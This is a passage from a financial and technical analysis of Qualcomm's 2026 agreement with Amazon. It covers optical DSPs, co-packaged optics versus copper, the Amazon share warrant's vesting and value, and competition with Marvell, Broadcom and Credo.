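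AWS took an early interest. Dave Brown, an AWS vice president, said in Marvell's announcement that optical links would play "an important role" in AI infrastructure, and Marvell has given Amazon a warrant tied to purchases of Photonic Fabric. Neither the statement nor the warrant proves that AWS will use Photonic Fabric with Trainium.

*AI architectures advance as Marvell powers data centers* (Albertson, 2026) reported that Marvell was pairing 2-nanometre optical SerDes with photonic memory, which would let AI chips use light to reach memory outside their packages. In November, Marvell agreed to combine with Lumentum, whose products include high-power lasers for co-packaged optics (Marvell, 2026). *Marvell to buy Lumentum in $115 billion all-stock deal* (Uko, 2026) reported that the companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2028.

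### How the designs compare

| Design | Energy per bit | Reach | Repair | Compatibility between vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module with full DSP | 14 to 16 picojoules | 500 metres to 2 kilometres | Swap the module | Well established |
| DSP on one side | About 10 picojoules | 5 to 500 metres | Swap the module | Good, but the receiving switch must suit it |
| Linear pluggable optics | About 6 picojoules (target) | Shorter, and limited by the copper at both ends | Swap the module | Needs tuning for each switch |
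| Co-packaged optics | About 5 picojoules (estimate) | Across a data hall (inferred) | Lasers can be separate, but engines are harder to replace | Limited, with open specifications at an early stage |
| Photonic Fabric | Not published | Within and between racks | May mean replacing the AI chip's package (inferred) | Probably needs matching chiplets at both ends (inferred) |

The energy figures for modules come from dividing Semtech's wattages by 1.6 terabits per second. The CPO figure comes from applying the 65 percent saving in Meta's tests, which used slower ports, to a module that uses 15 picojoules per bit. All of these figures cover only the optics and exclude the power used by the switch's SerDes, which works harder with LPO and probably less hard with CPO.

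Repair matters more the closer the optics are to the AI chip. If a module fails, the operator can replace just that part. But if an optical chiplet bonded to an AI chip fails, the operator could also lose the far more expensive AI chip.

### How long copper can last

Copper avoids most of these problems, since a plain cable has no laser to wear out. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, described copper as the company's approach to scale-up links within a rack. Broadcom is developing it further with 400-gigabit SerDes and co-packaged copper, in which the cable connects at the chip's package so the signal bypasses the lossy circuit board. Tan also called Broadcom the "de facto standard" in co-packaged optics. Because Broadcom sells both, it has little reason to push copper on customers who prefer optics, so its plans suggest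 that many still want copper.

The main reply is that copper has a short reach at 200 gigabits per lane. CableLabs (2026), the cable industry's research organization, adds that demand for AI computing grows about 4.5-fold a year, while each chip's efficiency only doubles every two years. At those rates, operators would need about three times as many chips each year. But they could put the extra chips into more groups of the same size, connected by the scale-out network, so growth alone doesn't require optical scale-up links.

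Marvell expects scale-up groups to spread over several racks and contain hundreds of AI chips, and Amazon's largest Trainium4 groups will probably be too big for plain copper to connect directly at full speed. Marvell and Broadcom therefore disagree less than they appear to in their marketing. Copper is likely to remain inside the rack for at least another generation, and the case for optics is strongest for groups that don't fit in one rack.

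### What each outcome would mean for Qualcomm

A switch with 512 lanes of 200 gigabits per second needs 64 modules at 1.6T. Ordinary modules would require 64 DSPs, which Qualcomm or a competitor could sell. LRO also requires 64, though they are simpler and might be cheaper. LPO and CPO require none. In every case, the switch chip still needs 512 SerDes lanes.

If LPO reduces Qualcomm's DSP sales, the company could still license its SerDes to other chipmakers, since LPO places heavier demands on the SerDes. In 2024, before Qualcomm bought it, Alphawave used its SerDes to drive LPO modules from InnoLight, a Chinese module maker, first at 64 and then at 128 gigabits per second per lane. These demonstrations used PCIe, a standard for connections between computer components, and did not test the Ethernet links in the Amazon announcement.

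Optical chiplets create demand for designs of die-to-die circuits, which carry data a few millimetres between chips in one package. But licensing these designs would probably bring Qualcomm much less revenue than selling a finished DSP for every module. Qualcomm would also have to persuade the designer of the switch or AI chip to license from it, and both Broadcom and Marvell have their own SerDes. If data centres keep using copper links for longer, Qualcomm can sell SerDes designs and DSPs for active electrical cables.

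DSP modules will not disappear soon. The market research firm Yole Group (2026) reports that Broadcom has introduced a DSP with 400-gigabit lanes that could lead to 3.2T modules. Qualcomm is developing chips for the same speed. Some links may need more signal processing if coherent-lite replaces PAM4 inside the data center.

Qualcomm has shown only parts of an optical chiplet. In September 2025, Alphawave exhibited 1.6T input-output chiplets and a 3-nanometre die-to-die design for use in optical chiplets, according to Converge Digest. Lightmatter's single-fibre demonstration used co-packaged optics that combine Qualcomm's SerDes chiplet with Lightmatter's photonics. Qualcomm's Tony Pialis said the work provided a path to 100 terabits per second per package. Lightmatter offers evaluation kits of these optics to selected customers.

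At its June investor day, Qualcomm also listed optical engines with integrated photonics among its technologies. Pialis said in Qualcomm's *Investor Day 2026 Transcript* (2026) that his team had worked on silicon photonics for more than five years. But neither Qualcomm's connectivity roadmap to 2028 nor the product list in its *Data Center Connectivity* includes a co-packaged product.

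## What Amazon has committed to buy and what Qualcomm has earned

Amazon has committed to some initial purchases from Qualcomm, but neither company has disclosed their value. The $4 billion and $60 billion figures in most news reports come from the warrant that Qualcomm granted alongside the agreement. Amazon would pay about $4 billion to buy all the shares the warrant covers, and it would have to spend up to $60 billion with Qualcomm before the last of them became available. Qualcomm expected its first revenue from Amazon in the final quarter of 2026, and it has not yet reported that quarter's results.

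### How the warrant works

The warrant lets an Amazon affiliate buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each until 3 September 2036. That is about 2.3 percent of the 1,070 million shares outstanding in early November, according to Qualcomm's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026). The warrant carries no votes or other shareholder rights until Amazon buys shares under it.

Amazon can buy only the shares that have vested, or become available. TMTPost, citing the filing, reports that 3.75 million shares (15 percent) vested on the day Qualcomm issued the warrant, based on Amazon's initial purchase commitments. The other 21.25 million vest in stages, triggered by commercial arrangements, purchase orders and actual purchases, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that advised Qualcomm on the warrant. TMTPost adds that the orders must be binding and that payments count toward vesting up to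 a total of $60 billion.

Of these triggers, a commercial arrangement may only set prices and terms for orders that Amazon never places. A binding order commits Amazon to buy particular goods, and a payment normally follows delivery. Some shares can therefore vest before Qualcomm has received any money, so news of further vesting would not by itself show how much Amazon had bought.

The shares that vested with the initial commitments are not a reliable guide to their dollar value, because the published terms don't set a fixed ratio of shares to dollars. If the two were proportional, the initial commitments would be 15 percent of $60 billion, or $9 billion. But Qualcomm may have granted the first batch of shares generously to get the agreement signed, so the true figure could be far lower.

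### What the $4 billion and the $60 billion mean

The $4 billion is what Amazon would pay to buy all 25 million shares at $161.26 each, or $4.03 billion in total. Reuters nevertheless described the warrants as "worth about $4 billion", The Next Web's *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (2026) called them a $4 billion position, and Futurum wrote of a total investment of about $4 billion. The warrant's value on exercise is the market price minus $161.26, multiplied by the number of vested shares. If the market price is below $161.26, Amazon gains nothing by exercising.

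Amazon may never pay the $4 billion either, because the warrant allows cashless exercise. If all 25 million shares had vested and the market price were $250, they would be worth $6.25 billion. Amazon could then give up 16.1 million of them instead of paying Qualcomm $4.03 billion in cash, and keep the remaining 8.9 million, worth $2.2 billion.

Some coverage treated the $60 billion ceiling on purchases as an order. Futurum's headline has Qualcomm landing a "$60 Billion" deal, although the article describes the staged vesting. An early Reuters story, *Qualcomm, Amazon to develop custom chips for AI data centers* (2026), said Amazon got its right to the shares "in exchange for $60 billion in business". A fuller Reuters story from the same day correctly reported that Amazon could buy "up to $60 billion" of products. CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking*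 also correctly refers to purchasing milestones, and Deutscher wrote that some of the shares were contingent on purchases of up to that amount.

The published terms do not oblige Amazon to reach the ceiling. Once it has met its binding commitments, it could apparently stop ordering, and under the warrant it would lose only its unvested shares.

### The discount for Amazon

The warrant works like a rebate whose size depends on Qualcomm's share price. At $180 a share, Amazon gains $18.74 on each share it buys, or about $469 million on all 25 million, which is 0.8 percent of $60 billion. At $250, it gains $88.74 a share, or about $2.2 billion, which is 3.7 percent of $60 billion.

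These percentages are based on Amazon spending the full $60 billion. If it spends less, the rebate can be a larger percentage of its spending, because 15 percent of the shares have already vested. In the table, the remaining shares vest evenly as Amazon pays. This is a simplification, because agreements and orders also trigger some of the vesting.

| Amazon's total purchases | Shares vested | Gain at $180 a share | Gain at $250 a share |
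|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 5.5 million | $103 million (2.1%) | $490 million (9.8%) |
| $20 billion | 10.8 million | $203 million (1.0%) | $961 million (4.8%) |
| $60 billion | 25 million | $469 million (0.8%) | $2,219 million (3.7%) |

Amazon keeps the shares that vested at the start whatever it orders next, so they give it no reason to buy more. On the same assumption, its incentive to spend another billion dollars is about 354,000 shares, on which it would gain $6.6 million at a share price of $180 or $31 million at $250. A difference of a few percent in chip prices or power consumption would easily outweigh that gain.

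Amazon's gain could also be zero, because it profits only if Qualcomm's shares rise above the fixed price of $161.26. Qualcomm's annual report puts the value of the shares held by outside investors at $134.0 billion on 27 March 2026, which works out at roughly $125 a share. At that price, Amazon would have no reason to use its right to buy. By contrast, when the chipmaker AMD granted OpenAI a warrant in 2025, it set the exercise price at one cent, so OpenAI's shares would be valuable at almost any market price once they vested.

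Even when Amazon would gain nothing by exercising the warrant immediately, the warrant has some value because the share price has ten years to rise and Amazon can let the warrant lapse if it doesn't. A standard option-pricing formula values the warrant at roughly $63 per share, or about $1.6 billion if all of it vests, which is 2.6 percent of $60 billion. This estimate assumes a share price equal to the exercise price, annual volatility of 35 percent, an interest rate of 4 percent and a dividend yield of 2 percent. A different volatility assumption would change the result considerably.

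US accounting rules generally treat a warrant like this as a price cut. The supplier estimates the warrant's value on the date of the grant and subtracts it from revenue as the customer buys. Qualcomm's reported revenue from Amazon should therefore be slightly lower than the amount Amazon pays.

### Whether optical parts count towards vesting

According to TMTPost's Chinese summary, the filing counts Amazon's purchases of Qualcomm's "server chip products, technology, systems and manufacturing services". That list does not mention optics. An optical DSP is a chip, but it sits in a module plugged into a server or a switch, and few engineers would call it a server chip. "Technology" is broad enough to cover licences for SerDes designs and perhaps the optical DSPs too. Whether optical DSPs count may also depend on whether "server" describes only the chips or everything in the list, which is impossible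 to determine from a translated summary.

The context suggests that optical products count toward the purchases the warrant rewards. Qualcomm presented the optical links and the custom chips as parts of one collaboration, and Sidley ties the warrant to a collaboration on "AI data center infrastructure". Reuters wrote of AI data-center chips "and related products". It would be odd for Qualcomm to reward Amazon for buying its processors but not the connectivity products announced the same day.

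The warrant refers to actual purchases by Amazon, but the module maker would normally pay Qualcomm for a standard DSP such as the O200. The warrant could have a clause that counts such indirect purchases, but the published summaries don't mention one. Without it, Amazon could install many Qualcomm DSPs and earn no shares for them. A design licence for Amazon's own chips would avoid the problem, since Amazon would pay Qualcomm directly.

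Even if every optical part counts toward the $60 billion, optics could probably supply only a small part of it. Judging by the re:Invent figures, AWS installs roughly 10 million optical components a year. If all of these were modules, each containing a Qualcomm DSP at an illustrative price of $100, Qualcomm would receive $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over the life of the warrant. That generous estimate is a sixth of the ceiling, and AWS splits its orders among several suppliers. To come near $60 billion, Amazon would have to spend most of the money on custom AI chips and the related systems and manufacturing.

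### Amazon's warrants from other suppliers

Amazon has similar arrangements with other companies that sell it data-center links. Applied Optoelectronics, an American maker of optical modules, granted Amazon a ten-year warrant in March 2025. According to the company's regulatory filing, the warrant lets Amazon buy up to 7.9 million shares at about $23.70 each, and full vesting requires purchases of up to $4 billion. A sixth of the shares vested immediately, close to the 15 percent in Qualcomm's case. Because Applied Optoelectronics sells finished modules, there is much less doubt that its optical products count toward vesting.

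Astera Labs, which makes retimers and switch chips for AI servers, granted Amazon warrants before it went public in 2024. In early 2026 it granted Amazon another warrant, for about 3.3 million shares at about $143 each, tied to purchases of up to $6.5 billion.

Warrants of such different sizes can be compared by what each would be worth if the supplier's share price rose to twice the exercise price. Amazon's gain would then equal the cost of buying the shares. That gain would be 6.7 percent of the maximum purchases for Qualcomm, about 7 percent for Astera Labs, and just under 5 percent for Applied Optoelectronics. Qualcomm's terms are therefore fairly ordinary, and its warrant is much larger than the others because Amazon could buy much more from it.

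Marvell's warrant is narrower because it vests only as Amazon buys Photonic Fabric chiplets. If purchases cause shares to vest, investors will know that Amazon is buying that technology. They would learn much less from vesting under the Qualcomm warrant, because purchases of custom chips alone could account for all of it.

Reuters described the Qualcomm deal as an example of the intertwined financing in the AI boom. The description fits because Amazon may come to own part of Qualcomm, and may profit when its own orders push up Qualcomm's share price. But Qualcomm has not lent Amazon money to buy its chips, as some suppliers do for financially weaker customers, and Amazon has little need for such a loan. Qualcomm's other shareholders bear the cost, because they would own a slightly smaller part of the company.

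### Qualcomm's data-center targets

Qualcomm set its current data-center revenue targets at its June 2026 investor day, before it announced the Amazon agreement. The targets are $5 billion in fiscal 2027, which runs from late September 2026 to September 2027, and more than $15 billion in fiscal 2029. The 2029 figure is part of a $40 billion target for chip revenue from outside the handset business, which Qualcomm (2026) published the same day.

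Qualcomm needs new revenue because Apple is replacing Qualcomm's modems with its own. On the July earnings call, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon put Qualcomm's fiscal 2026 revenue from Apple at about $7.5 billion, most of which would disappear in fiscal 2027. Akash Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's finance chief, called that a fair estimate, according to LSEG's *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026). He expected growth of more than 60 percent in automotive, connected devices and data centers to replace the lost revenue. Automotive and connected devices brought in $13.1 billion in fiscal 2026, so 60 percent growth would add about $7.9 billion. Meeting the $5 billion data-center target would supply almost two-thirds of that.

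The $60 billion ceiling is also ambitious relative to the targets. If Qualcomm's data-center revenue rose evenly to $15 billion in fiscal 2029 and then stayed there, with half of it coming from Amazon, Amazon's purchases would reach $60 billion in September 2035, a year before the warrant expires. If Amazon's share were a quarter, it would have spent only about $34 billion by the expiry date.

### Connectivity first, custom chips larger

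Cristiano Amon, Qualcomm's chief executive, said on the July call that the company planned to start with connectivity in fiscal 2026, followed by custom chips and AI accelerators in fiscal 2027 and server CPUs in fiscal 2028. Connectivity could come first because Qualcomm had bought Alphawave, a working business whose products customers were already testing.

But revenue from the custom chips should quickly overtake revenue from connectivity. Palkhiwala said in July that the first data-center revenue would come mostly from custom chips. When Amon explained on the same call how Qualcomm would get from $5 billion to $15 billion, he named several generations of custom chips, the accelerators and the CPUs, but not connectivity. He would probably have mentioned connectivity if he expected it to provide several billion dollars of the increase, though a spoken answer isn't a complete forecast.

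Amon also listed "SerDes connectivity" among Qualcomm's merchant platforms, which are products it sells to any customer rather than chips it makes for one. This supports the view that Amazon is getting standard optical DSPs, although Amon made the remark six weeks before the Amazon announcement and was talking about the whole product line.

The July call also helps explain Palkhiwala's comment in September that Qualcomm was "already in production" with Amazon. In July he said Qualcomm had purchase orders for custom chips from two very large cloud companies and had begun making the wafers. He expected revenue from both to start in the December quarter, the same quarter he later gave for Amazon. Amazon seems likely to be one of the two, and if so, his September comment was probably about a custom chip. Those purchase orders may also be some of the initial commitments behind the first 3.75 million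 shares, though Qualcomm has not made that connection.

The custom chips will be less profitable than Qualcomm's other products. Palkhiwala expected them to pull down the chip division's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 1.5 to 2 percentage points from its usual 48 to 50 percent. That is enough for a rough estimate of the margin on the custom chips themselves:

- Revenue from outside handsets would be about $21 billion in fiscal 2027, if it grows by 60 percent.
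- Qualcomm expects this to be more than half of the chip division's revenue, so the division's total would be at most about $42 billion.
- Data-center revenue of $5 billion would be about 12 percent of that total.
- To lower the average by 1.5 to 2 points, that 12 percent must earn a margin about 13 to 17 points below the usual one, or somewhere between 31 and 37 percent.

The estimate assumes that all data-center revenue comes from custom chips, which is only approximately true. Standard DSPs usually earn higher margins than custom chips because the designer can sell one design to many customers. Optics could therefore make up a larger share of Qualcomm's profit from Amazon than of its revenue from Amazon.

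### The November results

Qualcomm reported its fiscal 2026 results on 4 November. The fiscal year ended on 27 September, less than three weeks after the Amazon announcement and before the quarter in which Palkhiwala expected revenue from Amazon to begin.

Connectivity revenue is also hard to find in Qualcomm's accounts. *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion* (Baburajan K, 2026) gives $24.07 billion for handsets, $6.00 billion for automotive and $7.13 billion for connected devices. These add up to $37.20 billion, which matches the chip division's total of $37.21 billion apart from rounding, so the division has no separate data-center line. Any sales of DSPs or SerDes licences must be in one of those three categories, or in the roughly $470 million of revenue that came from neither the chip division nor patent licensing. Alphawave's entire 2024 revenue, about $308 million, is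 small enough to be included in either.

Qualcomm expects at least $650 million in data-center revenue in the quarter that ends in late December, about 6 percent of its expected total revenue, and growth in each later quarter of fiscal 2027. By the end of the fiscal year, it aims for an annualized rate of $7 billion, or $1.75 billion a quarter. If revenue rose in equal steps from $650 million to $1.75 billion, the four quarters would total $4.8 billion. To meet its $5 billion target for the year, which EconoTimes reports it kept, Qualcomm would need to start a little above $650 million or grow faster in the middle of the year.

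According to Baburajan K's report on the results, Qualcomm counts two customers for connectivity and three for custom chips and AI accelerators, with Amazon in both groups. Meta is the confirmed customer for CPUs. Chipmakers call these design wins, meaning that a customer has selected a part for a future product or data center. A design win normally comes before large orders but does not guarantee them.

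The list confirms that Qualcomm regards the optical work as a connectivity contract, separate from the custom chips. It also means Qualcomm has gained at least one connectivity customer since June, when Dolphin Research reported a single unnamed "anchor" customer. Amazon could be a new customer or that anchor customer.

The $650 million forecast for the December quarter combines connectivity with custom chips for at least two large customers. Investors will be able to see whether Qualcomm's data-center business is growing on schedule, but they won't be able to tell how much of the growth comes from Amazon's optical links unless Qualcomm begins to report connectivity separately.

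## Rival suppliers and how observers expected competition to change

Two other American chipmakers, Marvell and Broadcom, already dominate the market for optical DSPs. Marvell also has a five-year agreement to supply AWS with most of the kinds of connectivity chips that Qualcomm sells. Commentary on the Amazon deal focused mainly on the custom AI chips. The few observers who discussed the optical part expected more competition but couldn't tell how much of AWS's business Qualcomm would win.

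### The main suppliers

Marvell announced its AWS agreement, which also covers custom AI chips, in December 2024. If the five-year term began with the announcement, it ends in late 2029, so Marvell and Qualcomm would both be supplying AWS for about three years. The announcement includes no volumes, prices or promise of exclusivity. Marvell also agreed to use AWS's cloud for chip design, as Qualcomm did less than two years later.

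Broadcom makes both the electronics and the light sources, including switch chips, DSPs and two kinds of laser, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell's acquisition of Lumentum could challenge Broadcom's market leadership, says TrendForce*. Futurum lists Broadcom's chips among those AWS uses but doesn't name a contract.

Credo is best known for active electrical cables. William Blair's *Credo Technology Group Holding Ltd Initiation* credits it with pioneering them and says they reach up to seven metres. Credo sells whole cables, whereas Qualcomm sells chips to cable makers, so Qualcomm would compete with Credo through those makers. AllMind, a market-news service, lists Amazon, Microsoft and xAI among Credo's cable customers. It also reports a JPMorgan forecast that the market for these cables will reach $4 billion by 2028.

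Credo also sells optical DSPs and retimers. Its revenue in one quarter before the Amazon–Qualcomm deal reached $407 million, nearly as much as in all of fiscal 2025, according to Quartz.

Astera Labs overlaps less with Qualcomm's optical work. It makes retimers and switch chips for AI servers, so it is more likely to compete with Qualcomm's CU chips, which are for copper connections.

| Supplier | Main products for data-center links | Known business with AWS |
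|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Optical and copper DSPs, retimers, switch chips, Photonic Fabric | Five-year agreement from December 2024, and a warrant tied to Photonic Fabric |
| Broadcom | Switch chips, optical DSPs, lasers, co-packaged optics | AWS uses its chips, according to Futurum |
| Credo | Active electrical cables, optical DSPs, retimers | Cable customer, according to AllMind |
| Astera Labs | Retimers, switch chips | Warrants tied to purchases |
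| Qualcomm | Optical and copper DSPs, SerDes designs | The September 2026 agreement |

Nvidia is a less obvious rival because it designs DSPs for its own equipment. Burke (2026) says in *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell* that Nvidia reportedly expects its own chips to meet about half of its internal networking demand. That would leave a smaller market for other DSP makers, who could also lose sales for AWS's Nvidia machines if Nvidia supplies the optics with them.

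### Market shares

The published figures measure different markets, and some are easy to misread. In November 2026 the research firm TrendForce estimated that Marvell would rank fourth that year in semiconductors for wired communications, and the laser maker Lumentum eighth. Their combined share would be nearly 7 percent, behind only Nvidia and Broadcom, Semiconductor Today reports. That category is far broader than DSPs, so a company can have a few percent of it and still supply most of the DSPs in optical modules.

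Finet, a Hong Kong financial news site, reported in June 2026 that Marvell and Broadcom dominate the high end of the DSP market and that Credo, MaxLinear and others share the rest. It added that Chinese companies, which assemble many of the world's modules, depend on the two leaders for the DSPs in any high-end module they sell to North American AI companies.

The coherent market, in which Qualcomm sells the CO400, has different leaders. Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that specializes in optical networking, reported in April that Marvell and Acacia, a Cisco subsidiary, dominated coherent DSPs at 400G. Finet instead names Marvell and Broadcom, with perhaps 90 percent of the high end between them. Cignal AI tracks the coherent market closely, so its account is probably better. It expects much more competition at 800G, the CO400's speed, although its figures are for longer-distance modules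 than the CO400's.

None of these figures gives shares for 1.6T DSPs alone. The evidence supports calling Marvell and Broadcom the two leaders, but it doesn't show how much of AWS's supply comes from either company. *Marvell's Lumentum deal gives optical DSP rivals until 2028* (Liu, 2026) calls Marvell's optical DSP business "dominant".

### How the 1.6T signal processors compare

Qualcomm's rivals are ahead in production. Marvell introduced its first 1.6T DSP, Nova, in 2023 and its successor, Ara, in 2024, and Ara was shipping "in mass volume" by March 2026 (Marvell, 2026). Alphawave had announced its own 1.6T DSPs only a year earlier.

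| DSP | Process | Optical lanes | Power of a 1.6T module | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell Ara | 3 nm | 8 of 200G | 22 watts or less | Mass volume by March 2026 |
| Broadcom Taurus | 3 nm | 4 of 400G | No wattage given | Samples from March 2026, mass production by 2027 |
| Qualcomm O200 | 3 nm | 8 of 200G | No wattage given | Production increasing in 2026 and 2027 |

The 22-watt figure for Ara comes from a Marvell product demonstration. The module described earlier, with Marvell's DSP and Coherent's optics, uses 24 watts, so the choice of lasers and modulators can easily change power use by a couple of watts. Broadcom's current DSP with 200-gigabit lanes is in the same range, at under 23 watts per module. All of these companies are now at 3 nanometres, and Credo's latest 1.6T DSP, Cardinal, is also a 3-nanometre design, according to Quartz, so Qualcomm can't count on a newer process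 to give it lower power.

Taurus uses four fast optical lanes instead of eight slower ones. A module with a separate laser for each lane therefore needs four lasers instead of eight, which matters while lasers are scarce. Eight lanes at the same speed would make a 3.2T module. Liu reports in *Broadcom to mass-produce 400G single-lane PAM4 DSP by 2027* that Broadcom had finished developing the chip by the spring of 2026. Qualcomm's roadmap lists its 3.2T parts as in development for 2028.

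Burke thought Taurus could become the default DSP for the first wave of 1.6T modules, because Broadcom was sampling it at least several months before Marvell's newest coherent DSPs. That comparison leaves out Ara, which was already in those modules. Cignal AI (2026) expects shipments of 1.6T modules to exceed 10 million in 2026, before Taurus reaches mass production, so Taurus is more likely to matter in the next wave.

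Burke also notes that because testing takes so long, the first DSP designed into a module tends to stay there. Finet says overseas cloud companies require one to two years of testing. If testing of Alphawave's chips began when the company offered samples in March 2025, it would end between March 2026 and March 2027. This fits Qualcomm's schedule, but it also means Ara has had a long time to become established in AWS's modules.

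### What observers expected

CircleID described the deal as "potentially expanding competition" in computing and connectivity, but its summary doesn't name a supplier that might lose business.

Futurum gave the optical part the most attention. It called optics the part of the deal closest to producing revenue and "the hardest competitive ground", because of Marvell and Broadcom. It asked whether AWS would use Qualcomm as a second source (an additional approved supplier) or as the "primary socket" (the supplier of the main DSP in a design). Futurum expected the answer to show up in the supply chain of module makers before it did in Qualcomm's accounts.

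Qualcomm looks more likely to be a second source than the main supplier for 1.6T modules. Marvell has the earlier contract and a DSP that is already shipping in volume, and AWS would have little reason to replace a working part in every module. Qualcomm could have a better chance of becoming the main supplier at 3.2T, because every supplier will need a new chip and a new round of testing, but Broadcom expects to have its faster lanes in production first.

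Daniel Newman, also of Futurum, was more confident about the deal as a whole. "Amazon does not take equity in a vendor it plans to test-drive," he told Fierce Network. The warrant is weaker evidence of commitment than Newman suggests, because Amazon doesn't have to buy any shares and has accepted similar warrants from several other suppliers. Suppliers also offer warrants to win business, so this one is at least as much a sign of Qualcomm's eagerness as of Amazon's. The initial purchase commitments are better evidence, but they may not involve optics.

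Newman also pointed out that the $60 billion ceiling is four times Qualcomm's annual data-center target for fiscal 2029. Spread over the warrant's ten years, it averages $6 billion a year, or 40 percent of that target.

Two of the most quoted opinions on the deal come from Futurum, which says it does or has done research and advisory work for many technology companies, including those in its article. It also says the author owns no shares in them. These business ties are relevant, though they don't make its analysis wrong. NAND Research's *Qualcomm & AWS Ink Multi-Generation Deal for Custom AI Silicon* carries a similar disclosure.

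Other observers treated optics as a side matter. Constellation Research named AMD, Nvidia and Arm as the competition, all of them in computing chips. *Does Qualcomm's AWS Server Chip Deal Signal A Channel Shakeup?* (Martin, 2026) discussed Qualcomm's chances against Intel, AMD and Nvidia in servers. NAND Research compared Qualcomm with five rivals, almost entirely on AI chips, and left out Credo and Astera Labs, which are closer competitors in connectivity.

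Lilly (2026) reports in *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips* that Dave Altavilla, editor-in-chief of the technology site HotHardware, called the deal a validation of Qualcomm's purchase of Alphawave. NAND Research went further and called it the technology's "first commercial validation", but Alphawave was already selling optical chips for large cloud data centers in late 2024.

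### Lower prices and safer supply

The simplest reason for AWS to add a DSP supplier is to gain bargaining power. If Marvell knows that a module with a Qualcomm DSP has passed AWS's tests, it has to consider the price at which AWS would switch. This can lower Marvell's price even if AWS buys very few Qualcomm chips.

The effect depends on how many suppliers AWS already has. Its engineers have written that they buy DSPs from several vendors, so Qualcomm may be a third or fourth source. An extra supplier usually matters most to a buyer with only one, but it still helps a buyer with two, particularly if neither supplier has much reason to undercut the other.

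The money involved may also be small by Amazon's standards. A 20 percent cut in DSP prices would save $20 million if AWS needed a million 1.6T modules in a year and each DSP cost $100, the illustrative price from the estimate of optical spending. That saving would go first to the module makers, who buy the DSPs, and AWS would have to bargain for its share.

AWS might want a second DSP supplier even if it charged the same as the first, because a shortage could leave much more expensive hardware underused. The basic estimate for a cluster of 500,000 Trainium2 chips has one 1.6T module for every two AI chips. If 1,000 DSPs, worth $100,000 in total, fail to arrive, 2,000 AI chips could have less network capacity than they need. At an assumed $10,000 per AI chip, AWS would be unable to fully use $20 million of hardware.

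Qualcomm's chips protect AWS against only some shortages. Few foundries can make 3-nanometre chips, and if the same one makes Qualcomm's and Marvell's DSPs, a problem there would affect both. Qualcomm also doesn't make indium phosphide lasers, which Hsiao (2026), in *Marvell pays up for Lumentum, 33 times forward earnings*, calls one of the scarcest components in AI data-center networking. Qualcomm's O200 works with two common types of optics, but both need a laser.

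### Selling chips and optics together

NAND Research considers the combination of custom AI chips and connectivity to be Qualcomm's main advantage. It says that Marvell, Broadcom and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek don't offer both in a single deal with a cloud company.

Qualcomm can match Marvell's offer to AWS, but combining custom AI products with optical DSPs doesn't set it apart, because Marvell's 2024 agreement with AWS covers both. NAND Research describes Marvell's work on Trainium and Inferentia as a separate relationship, but it doesn't mention that the same contract also covers connectivity.

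Bundling can still be powerful against smaller competitors. Suppose Amazon spends $2 billion a year on Qualcomm's custom chips and needs $100 million worth of DSPs. Qualcomm could offer 2 percent off the custom chips if Amazon's module makers use its DSPs. This would save Amazon $40 million, the same as a 40 percent discount on the DSPs. A company that sells only DSPs would struggle to match that, but Marvell could make a similar offer by discounting its own custom chips.

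A bundle also has a technical advantage. If Qualcomm designs both the SerDes in an AI chip and the DSP in the module next to it, its engineers can test the copper connection between them before either part reaches a customer. But the module at the other end of the fibre usually plugs into a switch, whose chip would come from another company. Modules on links between two switches would get no benefit, and those links may account for half or more of the modules in a large cluster.

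AWS has its own reasons to buy the products separately. A discount spread over several products makes it harder to see what each one costs, and a delay in one could disrupt the others. AWS also writes its own specifications so that it can mix parts from different companies, and it is unlikely to give up that freedom for a small discount.

### The warrant and the cost of leaving

Futurum argues correctly that the warrant makes it more expensive for AWS to move orders away from Qualcomm, but the added cost is small for optical parts. By the earlier estimate of what Amazon gains from further spending, buying a $100 DSP elsewhere would lose Amazon 66 cents at a Qualcomm share price of $180, or $3.10 at $250.

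A rival could match that with a price cut of 1 to 3 percent. If purchases by module makers don't count toward vesting, the warrant gives AWS no direct reason to prefer a module with a Qualcomm DSP.

Marvell has also given customers warrants. Its agreement with Google lets Google buy a stake worth up to $12.2 billion, according to an early Reuters story by Rooprai, and Futurum says the warrant vests as Google's purchases rise toward $120 billion. If the $12.2 billion is what Google would pay for the shares and Marvell's share price doubled, Google would gain about 10 percent of the maximum purchases. The corresponding figure for Amazon and Qualcomm is 6.7 percent. Qualcomm's rivals can therefore offer similar incentives, and Marvell may already have offered a more generous one.

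The work of testing a replacement is likely to discourage AWS from switching DSPs more than any warrant would. This protects Marvell and Broadcom now, and it would protect Qualcomm from later entrants if AWS deploys Qualcomm's DSPs in large numbers.

### A new supplier that competes with its customers

Akash Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's finance chief, acknowledged that the company is "obviously a new player" in AI data centers, as Fierce Network reports. For a DSP supplier, inexperience matters because many faults appear only after a part has been running in thousands of links. Marvell says it has millions of high-speed lanes in use worldwide, and its engineers can use each fault they have found in them to improve the next chip or its firmware.

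Qualcomm is less new to data-center networking than its brand suggests, because the Alphawave team had been designing SerDes for eight years when Qualcomm bought it. Futurum reports that Qualcomm told investors Alphawave's earlier wins with hyperscalers were already growing into full production. Palkhiwala also pointed to Qualcomm's experience of making large numbers of chips on advanced processes. Alphawave lacked this experience and lost money in 2024, so a cloud company that liked its chips could reasonably have hesitated to depend on it for millions of them.

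Futurum is also concerned that Qualcomm competes with the companies it wants as customers. Qualcomm sells its own AI accelerators to anyone and also designs custom chips for cloud companies that rent out their own accelerators. The Saudi company Humain, for example, has committed to 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI systems, according to NAND Research, and could use them to offer services that compete with Amazon's. Futurum says Broadcom and Marvell deliberately avoid such conflicts.

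This objection is weaker for optical DSPs. AWS doesn't sell them, and Qualcomm doesn't make the modules that contain them, so Qualcomm competes with neither AWS nor the module makers in this business. Marvell may soon be in a more awkward position.

### Marvell's purchase of Lumentum

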